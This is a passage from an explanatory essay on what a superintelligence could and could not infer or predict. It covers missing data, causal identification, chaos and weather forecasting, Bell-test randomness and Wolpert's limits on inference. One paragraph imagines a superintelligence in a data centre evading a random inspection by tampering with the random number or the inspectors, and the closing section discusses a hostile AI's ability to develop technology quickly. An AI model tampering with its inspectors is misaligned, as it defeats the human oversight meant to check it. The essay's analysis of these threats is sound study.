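*Time Machine Experiments* still counted talkie among the largest vintage models in September 2026. Talkie's makers have estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. No one would expect the original ChatGPT to discover general relativity, even if it were given the equivalence principle. If a vintage model of that size failed to do so, the failure would therefore be weak evidence about a superintelligence, and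 researchers would first need to check any apparent success for later text that had leaked into the training data.

### Laws of physics that nobody has written about

Researchers can avoid leaks by inventing the laws themselves. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three sets of laws. In the first, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. The second is Aristotle's physics, which appears in training data mostly as an example of a mistake. The third, called Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics.

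For each world, the model received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, with no modern technical terms. It had to work out rules that explained them, restate the rules precisely enough for someone else to use, predict what would happen in new situations, and finally check its own work for errors. Each stage used a new session in which the model saw only its own earlier answers. Two language models marked the results, and a person settled the marks when the two disagreed too often.

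| World | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| Force equals mass times velocity | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 15 |

A run passed only if the model got the rules, the restatement and the predictions all right, so these numbers understate how well the models did at each stage. A model with a 74 percent chance of passing each of the three stages would pass all of them about 40 percent of the time. Zero passes in 15 runs is also compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 18 percent.

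The mistakes are more informative than the totals. In Decay World, the models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the size of the change wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. In the first world, for example, force equals mass times velocity, so a trolley pushed from rest with a constant force moves at a constant speed, and pushing it for twice as long takes it twice as far. In our world, the trolley keeps accelerating and goes four times as far. A model that reverted to ordinary physics would correctly predict a longer distance but give the wrong ratio.

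The models were also poor at noticing these errors. In at least two-thirds of the runs that contained a mistake, the model's review reported none.

This is evidence that training can hinder inference as well as help it. In Bayesian terms, the models seem to have given ordinary physics such a high prior that they favored it even where the observations ruled it out. A person who has spent years studying physics might make the same mistakes. Newer versions of the models Zhang tested have since come out, but no results on his worlds show how much they have improved.

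Models did much better in late 2026 on real physics, where they can rely on what they have learned. A Russian news report, *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), describes a test of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert almost a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of less than $3, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The physicists at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in their own solutions. Turning off internet access made little difference to the scores. But the problems called for known methods, so a model that remembers the right formulas does not have to infer new laws.

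*EurekaBench* (2026) comes closer to testing discovery. It has 26 long tasks in fields including neuroscience, chemistry and astrophysics, in which an AI agent runs experiments and proposes a mechanism to explain the results. *EurekaBench* scores the mechanism on how well it predicts new data and how many of 306 scientific insights it supports. Current agents beat human scientists at prediction but fell far short of them on insights, often because they focused on improving their predictions. This result matches the trend Shalyt and colleagues describe. It also suggests that a system could predict an apple's fall and a planet's orbit very accurately without inferring that the same law governs both.

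Astra missed only one physics problem, and every other model in the test missed it too. The problem was to find the differential equation behind a given curve, and its wording was ambiguous. When several equations produce the same curve, a better solver can list more of them but cannot tell from the curve alone which one the examiner meant.

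## When does more data of the same kind fail to settle a question?

The ambiguous curve is an example of what economists call an *identification problem*, a question that no amount of data of the same kind can settle. Ordinary surveys have such problems too.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether they support a policy. Only 600 answer, and half of those say yes. If all 400 silent people oppose the policy, 30 percent of the whole group support it. If all 400 are in favour, 70 percent do. In symbols,

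$$P(\text{yes}) = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{answered}) \times 0.6 + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{silent}) \times 0.4 = 0.3 + 0.4s$$

where s is the share of supporters among the silent people. The survey reveals nothing about s, which could be anything from 0 to 1. With 1,000 people, the luck of the draw could also shift each end of the range by about three percentage points. Asking a billion people would remove that error, but if 40 percent of them stayed silent, the range would still run from 30 to 70 percent.

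One way to narrow the range is to collect a different kind of data, for example by visiting a random sample of the people who did not respond and persuading them all to answer. The other is to assume something about the nonrespondents. If their support is within 10 points of the respondents', the true share lies between 46 and 54 percent. If support is the same in both groups, the true share is 50 percent.

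A prior gives a definite answer but doesn't remove the problem. A mind that considers every value of s equally likely, and treats the answers as uninformative about the silent people, will still spread its probability evenly from 30 to 70 percent after a billion interviews. A mind with a different prior will reach a different conclusion, and more interviews of this kind will never make the two agree.

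### Missing data and superintelligence

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised May 2026), the economists Dominitz and Manski doubt that the current kind of AI will handle such problems better than people do. One of their examples is a May 2024 poll on the US presidential election. Fewer than 1.4 percent of the people contacted responded, and 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump. If we assume nothing about everyone else, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. Pollsters get a single number by assuming that, within each group they weight by, people who don't respond have the same preferences as people who do.

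Stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the *law of decreasing credibility*. In the policy survey, an estimate of "50 percent" is more useful than "30 to 70 percent" but much easier to doubt.

Some data are missing because nobody could ever collect them. A patient who takes a drug can't also go without it, so the outcome without the drug is a *counterfactual*, what would have happened in other circumstances. A randomised trial can still estimate the drug's average effect by making the treated and untreated groups alike, but in real trials some patients drop out or don't take their assigned treatment.

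Dominitz and Manski argue that recording more about each person does not always make it safer to assume that the missing people resemble the others, though many statisticians think it does. For example, people take a job only if it pays enough for them, so those without jobs may have had lower wage offers than workers of the same age and education, and recording more characteristics won't necessarily remove that difference.

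Dominitz and Manski's mathematics applies to a superintelligence as much as to a pollster. Their forecast about AI is less secure, because they base it on published machine-learning methods for filling gaps in data, and most of those methods assume that the gaps are random. An AI system that can read the literature on missing data need not use them. It could compare thousands of old polls with the election results, which are a different kind of data, and estimate how much voters who don't answer polls usually differ from those who do. It would still have to assume that the next election will resemble the earlier ones. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that some future form of AI might find an approach that no human can now imagine.

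### Is a simpler explanation more likely to be true?

Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that gives shorter programs more weight, is a general way to choose between explanations that fit the same data. Dominitz and Manski reject the principle behind it. They know of no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and they point out that people disagree about what counts as simple. In a survey, the simplest assumption is that people who don't respond are like those who do, and Dominitz and Manski distrust that assumption most. Several climate models fit the only climate history we have, and they see no reason why the simplest should be the most credible.

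Some evidence supports a preference for simplicity. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real-world data are far more compressible than random data, and that neural networks favour compressible patterns. They converted tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks learned to make useful predictions even though the images had no visual structure. GPT-3 also assigned higher probability to number sequences that a short rule could generate, and even untrained language models had some of this bias.

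The defender can add that the razor should apply to all the evidence together. If silent voters had differed from respondents in the same way at many elections, the shortest description of all the polls and results would include that difference, even though the simplest assumption about a single poll would leave it out.

Past success gives a mind good reason to prefer simple guesses when somebody can eventually check its predictions. The reason is weaker for counterfactuals, because nobody can observe their outcomes and count how often the simplest guess was right. A mind could still prefer simple guesses about counterfactuals, but its success elsewhere would support this only if they were similar to the cases that could be checked.

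### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

People sometimes cite the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, as proof that no learning method is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the results of earlier days. There are eight possible histories:

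| Correct predictions | Number of histories |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

The table is the same for every prediction rule, because each morning's guess is correct in exactly half of the histories that fit the past. If all eight histories are equally likely, a rule that predicts the pattern will continue and a rule that predicts it will break are both right half the time.

But if we give all histories equal probability, we already assume that two tasty breakfasts are no evidence about the third. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming a universe where learning is impossible, and that Wolpert never justified that assumption. The theorems therefore don't show that all methods do equally well in our universe.

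A weaker result needs no such assumption. Any fixed rule for turning data into predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. So a superintelligence, like any other learner, must start with some expectations that don't come from its data. The theorems don't limit how well those expectations can fit our world, so they give no reason to doubt that a machine could learn far better than people do.

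### Why correlations don't determine causes

Suppose a hospital records which patients took a drug and which survived, and each of the four combinations accounts for a quarter of the patients. Half of those who took the drug survived, as did half of those who didn't, so the drug looks useless. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives two causal models that would both produce exactly these records. In one, the drug has no effect. In the other, it would save a quarter of all patients, but those patients never get it.

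| What the records show | Given the drug, if it has no effect | Given the drug, if it saves the patients who miss out |
|---|---|---|
| Took it and survived | Survives | Survives |
| Took it and died | Dies | Dies |
| Did not take it and survived | Survives | Survives |
| Did not take it and died | Dies | Survives |
| **Survival if everyone takes it** | **50 percent** | **75 percent** |

A billion more records would not favour either model.

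A correlation can even point the wrong way. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74 percent of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32 percent of those who don't. Yet 25 percent would survive if everyone took it, and 40 percent would if nobody did. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it for high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant people have, so the treated patients are likely to survive anyway.

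#### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels. *Seeing* covers which things tend to occur together, such as how often people who take a drug survive. *Doing* covers what would happen if somebody intervened, for example by giving everyone the drug. *Imagining* covers counterfactuals, such as whether a particular patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that questions about interventions are usually about the future and counterfactual ones about the past.

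Even a perfect trial may not settle what would have happened to a patient who had not taken the drug. Suppose a trial finds that half the patients survive with the drug and half without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half. A patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second. The trial results would be the same in both cases, however many patients took part.

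The *causal hierarchy theorem* of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that such examples are typical. For almost every causal model, complete data from one level leave some questions at a higher level open. "Almost every" means that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions for the step from seeing to doing, because whenever two things are correlated, a single hidden factor could be controlling both, with neither affecting the other. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reach a similar conclusion with a different definition of "almost every".

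The theorem is about information, so a faster computer doesn't help. A superintelligence that only observed the world, and assumed nothing about how it works, could not infer the effects of its own actions from correlations.

### When passive data are enough

People do learn about causes without experiments, by adding assumptions. In the blood-pressure example, suppose a researcher knows that doctors' choices depend only on blood pressure and on things that have no bearing on survival. The researcher can then compare patients with the same blood pressure:

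| | Share of all patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 31% |

Averaging each column by the size of the groups gives 25 percent survival with the drug and 40 percent without it, which are the true effects of treating everyone and no one. Written out, the calculation is

$$P(\text{survive} \mid do(\text{drug})) = \sum_z P(\text{survive} \mid \text{drug}, z)\,P(z)$$

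where z is the patient's blood pressure and "do" marks an intervention. If doctors also responded to how ill each patient looked, and nobody recorded that, the same calculation could give the wrong answer with no sign of an error in the records.

A natural experiment can replace knowledge of the doctors' habits. If a hospital with too few doses held a lottery for them, the winners and losers would be alike on average, and old records of the lottery would serve as a trial. Epidemiologists use genes similarly, because people inherit them partly at random. To use a gene that raises cholesterol, for instance, they have to assume it affects the heart only through cholesterol. Dominitz and Manski add that when some people ignore the lottery, this method gives the treatment's effect only for people whose treatment the lottery changed, who may not be the people a doctor wants to know about.

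Another common assumption, *faithfulness*, rules out influences that cancel exactly. It would reject the model in which the drug saves a quarter of patients, because only an exact coincidence hides the benefit in that model. That would be a mistake if the coincidence were real. Faithfulness also can't always show which way an influence runs. Suppose Ann tosses a coin and tells Bob the result, and Bob tells Carol, with each listener mishearing 10 percent of the time. If Carol had tossed the coin and the message had gone from her to Ann, the three people's beliefs would follow exactly the same probabilities, though a record of who spoke first would distinguish the two cases. If somebody made Ann believe "heads", Carol would believe it 82 percent of the time in the first case but 50 percent in the second.

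Once a researcher has drawn a diagram of what can affect what, a program can compute whether the data can answer a causal question. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) shows exactly when the data can. A superintelligence would therefore gain little over an ordinary program at this step, and its advantage would be in drawing the right diagram.

### Theories that make the same predictions

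Philosophers call a broader version of this problem the *underdetermination* of theory by evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes an example from Bas van Fraassen. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed, so a Newtonian could not determine by observation which is true. Critics reply that a sensible physicist would drop the claim about drift. John Earman's example is harder to dismiss. General relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that observers inside them could not tell apart, even if they lived for ever.

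Most philosophers doubt that such permanent ties are common. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin point out that new instruments and background knowledge can separate theories that once seemed to make identical predictions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. The same approach failed for Mercury's orbit because the error was in Newton's theory.

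Kyle Stanford worries more about theories that nobody has thought of. He argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory when the same evidence supported a very different one that they had not yet imagined, as happened with Newton's mechanics before Einstein. A superintelligence should do much better than people here, since it could think of more alternatives. At first this might make it less confident in the accepted theory, because each good alternative would take away some of that theory's probability.

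### How much does intelligence help?

A more intelligent mind could settle many questions that look hopeless to people. It might find a forgotten lottery in the hospital's archives, notice that two databases describe the same patients, or work out which intervention would reveal the most. A billion records left open which of the two models of the seemingly useless drug is right. The models differ only about patients who don't take the drug, so a good experiment would give it to ten of those patients, chosen at random. If the drug saves everyone who had been missing out, all ten will survive. If it does nothing, the chance that all ten survive is one in 1,024, so the result could be strong evidence for one model over the other.

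Even a superintelligent AI can't use observations to choose between hypotheses that predict the same observations. Suppose half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. No trial that only counts survivors can distinguish a drug that does nothing from one that saves the half who would have died and kills the half who would have lived. Studying how the drug acts in the body might distinguish them, because it provides a different kind of data.

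A mind may also be able to choose well without an answer. Dominitz and Manski say the first step in decision theory is to discard any action if another does at least as well in every remaining possibility and better in at least one. If a government will adopt the policy in the survey only when at least a quarter of people support it, a range of 30 to 70 percent is narrow enough to decide. But if it requires a majority, it must find out more about the people who didn't respond or take a risk.

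## Which future events can no mind predict?

A forecaster cannot collect data on events that have not happened yet, whereas a pollster can still visit people who did not answer. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that would not need data from the future to predict it. It would know every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse all of it. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain".

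Heninger and Johnson reply that superintelligence is not omniscience. They leave open whether the laws of physics fix the future exactly. If the laws do, a mind that knows the present only approximately may still be unable to predict the future even approximately. This happens in a *chaotic system*, where small errors in the mind's knowledge of the present grow exponentially into large errors in its predictions.

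### The prediction horizon

Suppose a mind's initial error is δ, and errors grow at a rate λ. After a time t the error is δ multiplied by e to the power of λt. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size Δ, at a time T:

$$\delta e^{\lambda T} = \Delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Reducing the initial error δ by a factor of a million extends the prediction horizon by ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 13.8/λ. If errors double every day, that adds about 20 days, and the next millionfold improvement adds only another 20. To gain a whole year, the mind would have to measure about 10¹¹⁰ times more precisely.

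Computing power does not appear in the formula. A better computer can reduce rounding errors and solve the equations more accurately, but it can't supply digits that nobody measured.

### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, analyses a simple case in which a ball moves without friction among three round disks, each of radius R and at least a distance L from the others. If the ball's path towards a disk is off-centre by a distance b, the ball hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ.

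Now take two paths that approach side by side, a tiny distance db apart. They hit the disk at angles that differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ), and they leave in directions that differ by twice that. By the time they reach the next disk, they have travelled at least L, so their new separation is

$$db' \;\ge\; 2L\,d\theta \;=\; \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db$$

With R = 2 centimetres and L = 5 centimetres, every bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. Heninger starts with an uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom.

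| Bounces | Uncertainty | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 nanometres | An atom |
| 3 | 12.5 nanometres | A large protein |
| 6 | 1.6 micrometres | A bacterium |
| 8 | 0.04 millimetres | A fine hair |
| 10 | 1 millimetre | A pinhead |
| 11 | 5 millimetres | A pea |
| 12 | 2.4 centimetres | More than the radius of a disk |

After 12 bounces, one path could strike the middle of a disk while the other misses it entirely.

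Quantum mechanics allows a ball this heavy to be placed far more precisely than an atom's width, contrary to what Heninger says. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets a trade-off between knowing an object's position and knowing its velocity, but the trade-off weakens as mass increases. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, it allows a combined uncertainty of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres at the first disk, ten million times smaller than an atom. Rough surfaces and the thermal motion of atoms make atomic precision a sensible practical limit, but the quantum limit is closer to 22 bounces than 12. Ten million times more precision therefore adds only ten bounces, which illustrates Heninger's main point.

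### Is ten days the limit for weather?

Heninger and Johnson's everyday example is the weather. They write that more than about ten days ahead, simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

A single forecast can still predict a particular day's weather only about ten days ahead. Meteorologists often call a forecast skilful while its predicted departures from normal correlate at 0.6 or higher with the actual ones. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model whose forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern about five kilometres up stayed skilful for 9.1 days. Forecasts from Pangu-Weather, an established AI model, stayed skilful for 9.3 days.

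Weekly averages are predictable for longer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a live competition in which teams make probability forecasts of temperature, pressure and rainfall three and four weeks ahead. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models beat forecasts based on the historical climate at both ranges from September to November 2025, and seven did in the following three months. The leading model used machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. ECMWF still describes beating the historical baseline at that range as challenging.

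These forecasts rely on conditions that change slowly. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026), the atmosphere loses the information in its starting state within roughly two to three weeks. After that, the useful information comes from sea temperatures, soil moisture, and large patterns such as the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical cloud and rain that drifts eastwards for weeks. A mind can also predict the statistics of a chaotic system without predicting its path. For example, people can expect January in Oslo to be cold without knowing the weather on each day.

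#### Can better measurement push the limit back?

The horizon formula suggests that better instruments would always buy more time, but the atmosphere may be less generous. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones. In a common model of turbulence, an error takes a certain time to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as wide, and only 0.63 times as long when the eddies are half the size. Each extra halving of the smallest eddy that instruments can see therefore adds less time than the last:

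$$1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + 0.63^3 + \dots \approx 2.7$$

Measuring ever smaller eddies, even perfectly, would not extend the forecast horizon beyond 2.7 times the first step. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, and it limits prediction more strictly than ordinary chaos does.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, review earlier estimates of how far ahead the weather can be predicted. One study found that cutting today's errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend skillful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Detailed simulations gave a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

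Vonich and Hakim think the limit of weather prediction may be further off. They ran GraphCast, an AI weather model, from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared the forecast with what happened, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, yet they cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed skilful for 27.5 days.

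The method chose each starting state using up to 32 days of the weather that followed, so these were not forecasts in the usual sense, and the starting state could carry information about what came next. Part of the adjustment also compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to find such states in advance.

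Small eddies may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns. The AI weather model GraphCast can't be used to settle this, because tiny errors don't grow explosively in it as they do in detailed physical simulations. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that four newer AI models also reproduce that early growth poorly, although it tested only one starting date.

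Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion. They trained networks of the same design on data from a simplified mathematical atmosphere. In networks trained on the full data, small errors grew much as the butterfly effect predicts, but forecasts of the large-scale pattern were about seven times worse than those from networks trained only on coarse data. A superintelligence might likewise forecast best by learning the average effect of small eddies instead of simulating each one. But the real atmosphere still contains those eddies, so a model that omits them can't show that they don't matter. Two to three weeks remains the best-supported limit for forecasting a particular day's weather, though a limit of a month is still possible.

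Friction and mixing wipe out differences, so many pasts lead to nearly the same present. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a model to run backwards from the present weather, and it was skilful for only 6.5 days. Laplace, by contrast, thought the intelligence he imagined would see the past as clearly as the future.

### Steering instead of predicting

A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post objected that chaotic systems can also be steered, because the sensitivity that magnifies an error also magnifies a deliberate nudge. Moving the pinball sideways by one atom's width changes its position 12 bounces later by at least 2.4 centimetres, so a mind could in principle control its path with almost no force.

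But to choose the right nudge, the mind has to know the ball's path about as precisely as it would need to for a prediction. Otherwise the nudge only replaces one unknown path with another.

Repeated observation can keep the ball under control even though its path can't be predicted far ahead. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre before each bounce, and a mechanism then corrects its path. By the next disk the error has grown to about half a millimetre, and the camera measures the ball's position again. The ball could stay among the disks for as long as the equipment works, although someone who looked only once with the same camera could predict just three bounces. Control theorists have proved that if each step multiplies errors by five, such a controller must receive at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, new bits per step.

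Other commenters similarly argued that a controller can steer a chaotic system only while in contact with it, and that rivals with their own sensors can cancel a small push. To steer a storm, a mind would need instruments and machines throughout a large volume of air, and nobody has shown how to do that. Steering a pinball is far easier. Heninger notes that professional players keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the table by catching it on a flipper and aiming for a few reliable ramps. The 12-bounce limit applies to a mind that can't touch the ball or look at it again, a position that a superintelligence with hands and cameras could often avoid.

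### Events with no hidden cause

The facts that settled the coin toss in the sealed room existed, but the mind lacked them. Some quantum events are stronger cases of unpredictability, because experiments give good reason to think that no such facts exist.

The evidence comes from *Bell tests*, named after the physicist John Bell. One version is a game for two devices in separate laboratories. Each device receives a random question, 0 or 1, and must answer 0 or 1 before light could bring it the other device's question. If both questions are 1, the devices win by giving different answers. Otherwise they win by giving the same answer.

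Suppose hidden facts fixed every answer in advance. Write a₀ and a₁ for the first device's answers to questions 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ for the second's. To win every time, they would need

$$a_0 = b_0, \qquad a_0 = b_1, \qquad a_1 = b_0, \qquad a_1 \ne b_1$$

The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last. Devices with fixed answers can therefore win at most 75 percent of the time. Quantum theory predicts that devices sharing a pair of entangled particles can win 85.4 percent of the time. In 2015, teams in Delft, Vienna and Boulder exceeded limits of this kind in experiments that closed the main loopholes.

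A mind that could list the devices' answers in advance would have exactly the kind of fixed list that can't win more than 75 percent of the time. So a higher score limits how well anyone could have predicted the answers. If the devices win a share w of the games, and S = 8w − 4, then the chance of guessing one device's answer, even for someone who knows the question, is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{2 - \frac{S^2}{4}}$$

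If two quantum devices win 75 percent of rounds in the CHSH game, a predictor could know a device's answers with certainty. At 80 percent, the predictor could guess right at most 87 percent of the time, and at 85.4 percent, no one can do better than a coin toss. Engineers can run many rounds and condense the partly unpredictable answers into a shorter string that is almost perfectly random. In 2025, NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder opened a public service that produces random strings this way, and it succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts in its first 40 days.

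The certificate depends on some assumptions:

- The questions must be independent of the devices. A mind that controlled the questions could prepare matching answers.
- No signal may pass between the devices during a round, and the answers must not leak out early.
- The guessing formula assumes that quantum theory is correct. A weaker limit needs only the rule that nobody can send messages faster than light.
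- The ordinary computers that record and process the answers must work honestly.

Some physicists accept a theory in which the hidden positions of particles determine every result, through influences that travel faster than light. Even in that theory, nobody can learn those positions well enough to predict results better than quantum probabilities allow. In the many-worlds interpretation every result happens, but Heninger points out that this doesn't tell an observer which one they will see.

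Some quantum certificates of randomness are weaker than those that rest on a Bell test. In 2025, researchers from JPMorgan Chase, Quantinuum and other institutions certified random bits from a single quantum computer on the assumption that no ordinary computer could imitate it fast enough. A superintelligence could undermine that certificate by finding a better algorithm, but this would not undermine a certificate based on a Bell test.

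### A machine inside the world it predicts

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), David Wolpert found a limit that does not depend on chaos or quantum mechanics. He starts with the set U of all possible histories of a universe. An *inference device* is any part of that universe with a setup, X, which includes the question someone asks it, and a conclusion, Y, which is either yes or no. Since the device is part of the universe, each history u in U fixes both X(u) and Y(u).

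The device can infer a quantity if, for each of its possible values, there is a setup that makes the device answer correctly whether the quantity has that value. The answer must be correct in every history that contains the setup. This definition covers observing and remembering as well as predicting.

Any such device fails when the quantity it is asked about is its own conclusion. One of the questions is then "Will your conclusion be no?" If the device concludes yes, the right answer was no, and if it concludes no, the right answer was yes. The argument resembles Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, but it applies even to a device with unlimited computing power in a deterministic universe. So Laplace's intelligence could not be both part of the universe and infallible about all of it.

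According to a second theorem, if people can set up two devices independently, at most one device can infer the other's conclusions. Otherwise, someone could set the first to conclude whatever the second concludes, and the second to conclude the opposite of the first, and no history could satisfy both settings.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) shows that this limit weakens when the devices may sometimes be wrong. If the combinations of settings that cause errors are rare, both devices can be almost perfectly accurate. But if a separate fair coin chooses between two settings for each device, the product of their accuracies can't exceed 1/4, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy.

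These limits don't make tomorrow's rain harder to forecast, because the rain doesn't depend on what the forecaster's screen shows. Wolpert says that the limits are often irrelevant in practice. Scott Aaronson told Scientific American, in *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, that being part of the universe always seemed an obvious constraint on predicting it, though he thought it useful to spell out the assumptions.

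The theorems also do not rule out every prediction that affects its own subject. Suppose a city announces how many drivers will take a detour, and fewer drivers take it when the announced number is high. If the number of drivers changes without sudden jumps as the announced number changes, there is a number that would come true if announced, and a good forecaster can look for it. The forecaster fails only when every possible announcement would prove false, as when a rival hears the prediction and is determined to do the opposite.

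### Lives and world events

Poor predictions of human affairs don't by themselves show that the events were unpredictable. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) distinguishes two sources of error in AI forecasts: uncertainty about the starting conditions and faults in the model. A more intelligent forecaster can correct the faults, but reducing the uncertainty takes better observation.

The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, is a well-known case of failed prediction. The organisers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. Compared with guessing the average, even the best entries reduced the squared error by only about 20 percent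 for grades and material hardship, and by about 5 percent for the other outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

Those results show that the methods of the time could predict little from that survey, but they don't show how much any method could predict. The teams could train their models on only about half the families, a small sample for so many variables, and surveys leave out much of what happens in a home. Some of the researchers later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that people should expect some unpredictability in such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. A superintelligence with the same survey might do somewhat better. With the families' messages, school records and bank statements, it would probably do much better, but some outcomes depend on accidents that happened after the data were collected.

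AI systems have made more measurable progress in forecasting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting such events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around November 2026. GPT-4.5 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence of how current systems compare.

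A system that overtook the superforecasters still might not foresee everything. Suppose the available evidence gives each event either a 10 or a 90 percent chance. A forecaster who reports those probabilities will score 0.09 on average, and no amount of thought can improve on that. A forecaster who finds new evidence that justifies probabilities of 3 or 97 percent will improve the average score to about 0.03. The remaining uncertainty is unpredictable only if nobody could have collected evidence that would reduce it; otherwise, it was merely unpredicted.

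People can also make an event unpredictable on purpose. Suppose an agency announces that it will use a certified quantum random number, generated tomorrow, to choose which of 100 data centres to inspect. If the certificate's assumptions hold, a superintelligence running in one of those centres has a 1 percent chance of naming the right site today. It could improve those odds only by tampering with the number or the inspectors.

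## How far can reasoning replace experiments?

A mind that can't infer a fact can often discover it by experiment, but experiments take time, money and equipment. The more of them a superintelligence could replace with reasoning, the faster it could develop new technology, and the less warning people would have if it were hostile.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In the book's online companion, under the heading *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they answer readers who expect slow experiments to limit such a system.

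They concede that a mind thinking a thousand times faster than people would not invent things a thousand times faster. They compare it to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if a share w of a project's time goes on waiting for the world, and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

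$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

If w is 20 percent, this factor can never exceed five.

But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clever mind to reduce the waiting too. It might realise that old observations already contain the answer, think of a quicker test, or learn more from each round of tests. Suppose one of 1,000 bottles is contaminated and each test takes a day. A laboratory with ten test kits could give each bottle a ten-digit binary number. For each digit, it would mix samples from all the bottles with a 1 in that place and test the mixture. The next day, writing 1 for each positive result and 0 for each negative would give the number of the contaminated bottle.

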